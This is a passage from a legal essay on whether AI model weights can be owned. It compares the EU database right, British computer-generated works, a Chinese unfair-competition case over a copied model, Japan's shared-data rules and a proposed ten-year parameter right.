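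In the one-weight model, the training example of 2 and 3 existed before training, and training produced the weight of 1.5. The cost of collecting text may therefore support a right in the dataset, but the cost of computation is spent on creating the weights.

The post acknowledges that this requirement is hard to meet and suggests several ways around it. One is that weights are only numbers, which already exist in the abstract and in the training data. But the same argument would apply to the board's lists. Every horse on them existed beforehand, yet drawing up the lists still counted as creating data. Another is that training is an investment in presentation, because it gives raw data a methodical structure. But nobody can use the weights to consult the dataset in an orderly way, and most of the training text can't be recovered from them.

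The post also suggests that weights represent existing information in another form. This is more plausible, but it could work against the developer. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), which also supports the database right, treats weights as a copy or adaptation of the training works. It concludes that generating any output would then require permission from the owners of those works.

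If a court accepted the argument, the right would let a developer stop strangers from copying or distributing a substantial part of the file, so an open-weight licence would no longer depend on contract alone. The right lasts 15 years and can start again after a substantial new investment, which might include retraining. But only makers based in the EU qualify, so a French developer such as Mistral could claim the right but Meta could not.

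### British copyright without an author

In the UK, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. This copyright lasts for 50 years. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, acknowledges an apparent contradiction, because the section covers only works without a human author, but the courts now expect an original work to show its author's "personal touch". The government thought a court was unlikely to find that the section could never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect, but no case shows how a work could meet both conditions.

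The government proposes to remove the protection, having found minimal evidence that anyone uses it. In an online survey, 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping it. Many of them worked in the creative industries, but AI companies also showed little interest in the protection. OpenAI said removal would not affect the company because it doesn't claim copyright in outputs. These answers are weak evidence about weights, since the consultation was about outputs such as text and pictures.

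The timing is uncertain. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, the chair of the culture committee wrote that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take, and asked which minister was now responsible. A developer could still try to rely on section 9(3), but the government wants to remove it.

The British rules on sound recordings would be a better template for a right in weights. They require no creativity, so a recording of birdsong gets similar protection to a recording of music. Anyone else may still record the same bird, and a comparable right in weights would cover one developer's file while leaving others free to train a similar model. Some respondents suggested protecting computer-generated works in the same way as sound recordings, for between two and ten years.

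### What the Beijing court protected

Douyin won its case against Yiruike without showing authorship, secrecy or registration. Douyin had launched its animated-character effect on 15 June 2020, and Yiruike launched a similar one 50 days later. The Beijing court inferred copying from Yiruike's likely access to the model, the similarity of the two models and the lack of evidence that Yiruike had developed its own. It found that Yiruike had avoided the cost of training data and computing and had drawn users away from Douyin. The National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) translates an official summary of the case.

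The Supreme People's Court included the case in a list of typical cases in September 2025. It publishes such cases to encourage consistent decisions, although Chinese courts do not follow precedent the way American courts do.

Liao Huijiao (2026), in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数* ("On AI model parameters as independently protected property"), welcomes the result but criticises the reasoning. The general clause on business ethics has no time limit and no exceptions, so the ruling comes close to giving Douyin an absolute right. The protection also depends on competition between the parties, so it might not cover someone who moved the model's weights into a medical imaging system or leaked them without seeking a profit.

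Liao also points out that Douyin's model ran on its users' phones. According to an expert opinion in the case, Yiruike may have extracted the model from the app. Chinese law generally permits reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product, and Liao thinks the court gave too little reason for treating it as unfair here.

A more basic criticism is that some of the "parameters" the court compared were not weights. The judgment lists the number of input and output channels, the size of the convolution kernels (the small grids of weights that scan an image) and the distance they move at each step. Engineers choose these settings before training, so two models can share all of them and still have entirely different weights. According to Liao, some technical commentators suspect that Yiruike distilled Douyin's model and never copied its file. The case is therefore good evidence that a Chinese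 court will protect a trained model, but weaker evidence that the court found copied weights.

Other Chinese rules may cover similar conduct. The law firm Han Kun (2026) reports that the 2025 revision of the unfair competition statute added a provision against obtaining or using other people's data by improper means, such as getting around technical protection. Decrypting a model in an app might break this rule if weights count as data. Another article by Han Kun (2026) describes a December 2025 judgment in which the Supreme People's Court protected training code and a labelled database as trade secrets.

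### Japan's rule for shared data

Japan has no law specifically about AI models. Chambers explains that each element of an AI system may qualify for protection under copyright law, patent law, trade secret law or the rules on "shared data with limited access". Japan added the shared-data rules to its Unfair Competition Prevention Act in 2018, for businesses that sell or share data too widely to call it secret.

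According to the Japanese economy ministry's *Guidelines on Shared Data with Limited Access* (2019), such data is technical or business information that a business accumulates to a significant extent, manages electronically and provides to specific persons on a regular basis. "Specific persons" can include anyone who pays. The law forbids taking such data by theft, fraud or other wrongful means, and using or disclosing data taken in that way. It provides injunctions and damages but no criminal penalties.

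A developer that licenses a weights file to hundreds of paying customers seems to fit this definition well. Meta's first LLaMA release is a harder case. The researchers who met Meta's conditions for receiving the file were probably specific persons, but the file was free, and under the guidelines someone who gives data away may have no business interest to defend in court. If people downloaded the leaked file without knowing about the leak, the law would forbid them to pass it on once they found out, but it does not appear to forbid them to keep using it.

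The rule excludes data that the public can get for free, so a developer that publishes its weights for everyone would again have to rely on its licence. Itakura and colleagues (2022), in *学習用データセットおよび学習済みモデルのライセンスに関する法的問題* (on legal problems in licensing datasets and trained models), report that developers often use open-source software licences for trained models that are not copyrighted works. They consider such a licence valid when it isn't immediately clear whether copyright covers the model. The licence helps the developer against someone who accepted it, but not against Ben.

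### A ten-year right in parameters

Liao, a doctoral researcher at Tongji University, proposes a separate Chinese statute for parameters, modelled partly on the laws for chip layouts. The right would last ten years and belong to the developer whose work added value to the parameters. It would prohibit others from using a model's weights without permission or obtaining them without permission, including by working them out from the model's answers. Training a similar model would remain lawful, and the right would not cover distillation.

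Liao compares a developer to a plant breeder, who selects and crosses plants but doesn't design each leaf. This comparison fits better than authorship, because breeders can have rights in a new variety without having expressed anything in it. It also explains why the random starting values of the weights wouldn't matter.

If a company fine-tuned someone else's model and gave it a new ability, the company would own the added part. Someone who changed the weight in the one-weight model from 1.5 to 1.9 would have a claim to the change, but would still need permission to use the original 1.5. Unlawful training data would not cancel the right, whereas under section 103(a) of the US statute it can reduce the developer's copyright. The owners of the data would have to sue over the training separately.

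The proposal is stricter than the chip statute on reverse engineering, allowing it only for research, evaluation and safety assessment. Liao reasons that a competitor who takes apart an ordinary product must still understand it and build another, while someone who extracts weights immediately has a finished product. This is a sound reason to restrict the reuse of extracted weights, but a weaker reason to restrict study by a competitor that then trains its own model.

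This table compares the proposal with the existing regimes:

| Regime | Subject matter | Author requirement | Term | Main exceptions | Independently trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip statute | Chip layouts, not weights files | A creator who did not copy | 10 years | Reverse engineering, good-faith buyers | Outside the Act, which also permits independent layouts |
| EU database right | Databases, doubtful for weights | None, but a substantial investment | 15 years, renewable | Insubstantial parts, some teaching and research | Free |
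| UK computer-generated works | Original works without a human author | The person who made the arrangements | 50 years | Ordinary copyright exceptions | Free |
| Chinese unfair competition law | Model structure and parameters, in Douyin's case | None | None stated | None stated | Free, but the developer may need evidence of its own work |
| Japanese shared data | Data supplied to specific persons | None | None fixed | Data the public can get for free, some good-faith buyers | Free |
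| Liao's proposal | Learned weights and biases | None, the developer owns them | 10 years | Reverse engineering for research, evaluation and safety | Free, even after distillation |

### Do developers need a new right?

Developers already pay to train models without any recognised copyright in the weights. This counts against the usual argument for a new right, which is that nobody will pay for training if others can copy the result cheaply. The UK government also notes that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without special protection for computer-generated works, but this is weaker evidence because the three countries differ in many other ways.

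Developers of closed models can usually prevent copying without any new law. In the Wolters Kluwer summary of her paper, Gonzalez Otero found no justification for a sui generis right because developers control access to their models in practice. Her example was GPT-3, which customers could reach only through OpenAI's servers. A thief can get around that control, but trade secret law works best against thieves.

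Her argument doesn't cover open-weight models, whose developers have given up control. Liao warns that without a property right these developers will stop publishing, but Liao's own figures show that they publish weights anyway. Of 149 foundation models released in 2023, about two thirds were open, and people have downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 others from them. Liao uses the Qwen numbers to argue, correctly, that no developer can police so many users by contract.

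Those 170,000 models would create a practical problem under Liao's rule on fine-tuning. If each company in a chain owned the value it had added, a user of the final model might need permission from all of them, and would have to work out which changes still mattered. An open licence could give that permission in advance, but then the new right would add little beyond a way to enforce the licence's other terms.

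A national right would also take time to work across borders. The chip statute protects foreign owners mainly if their countries protect American layouts, or if they first sell the chip in the United States. General protection for owners from all World Trade Organization countries began only in June 1996, more than eleven years after the Act, which is far longer than the leaked LLaMA weights took to spread.

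The best remaining argument for a property right is that it could curb misuse by letting a developer enforce its ban on spam or fake reviews against Ben. But it would also let the developer enforce a ban on competing models against him, unless the statute ruled that out, and the developer could choose not to enforce the spam ban at all. A legislature that wants to stop Ben from sending spam can prohibit the spam directly, whichever model he uses.
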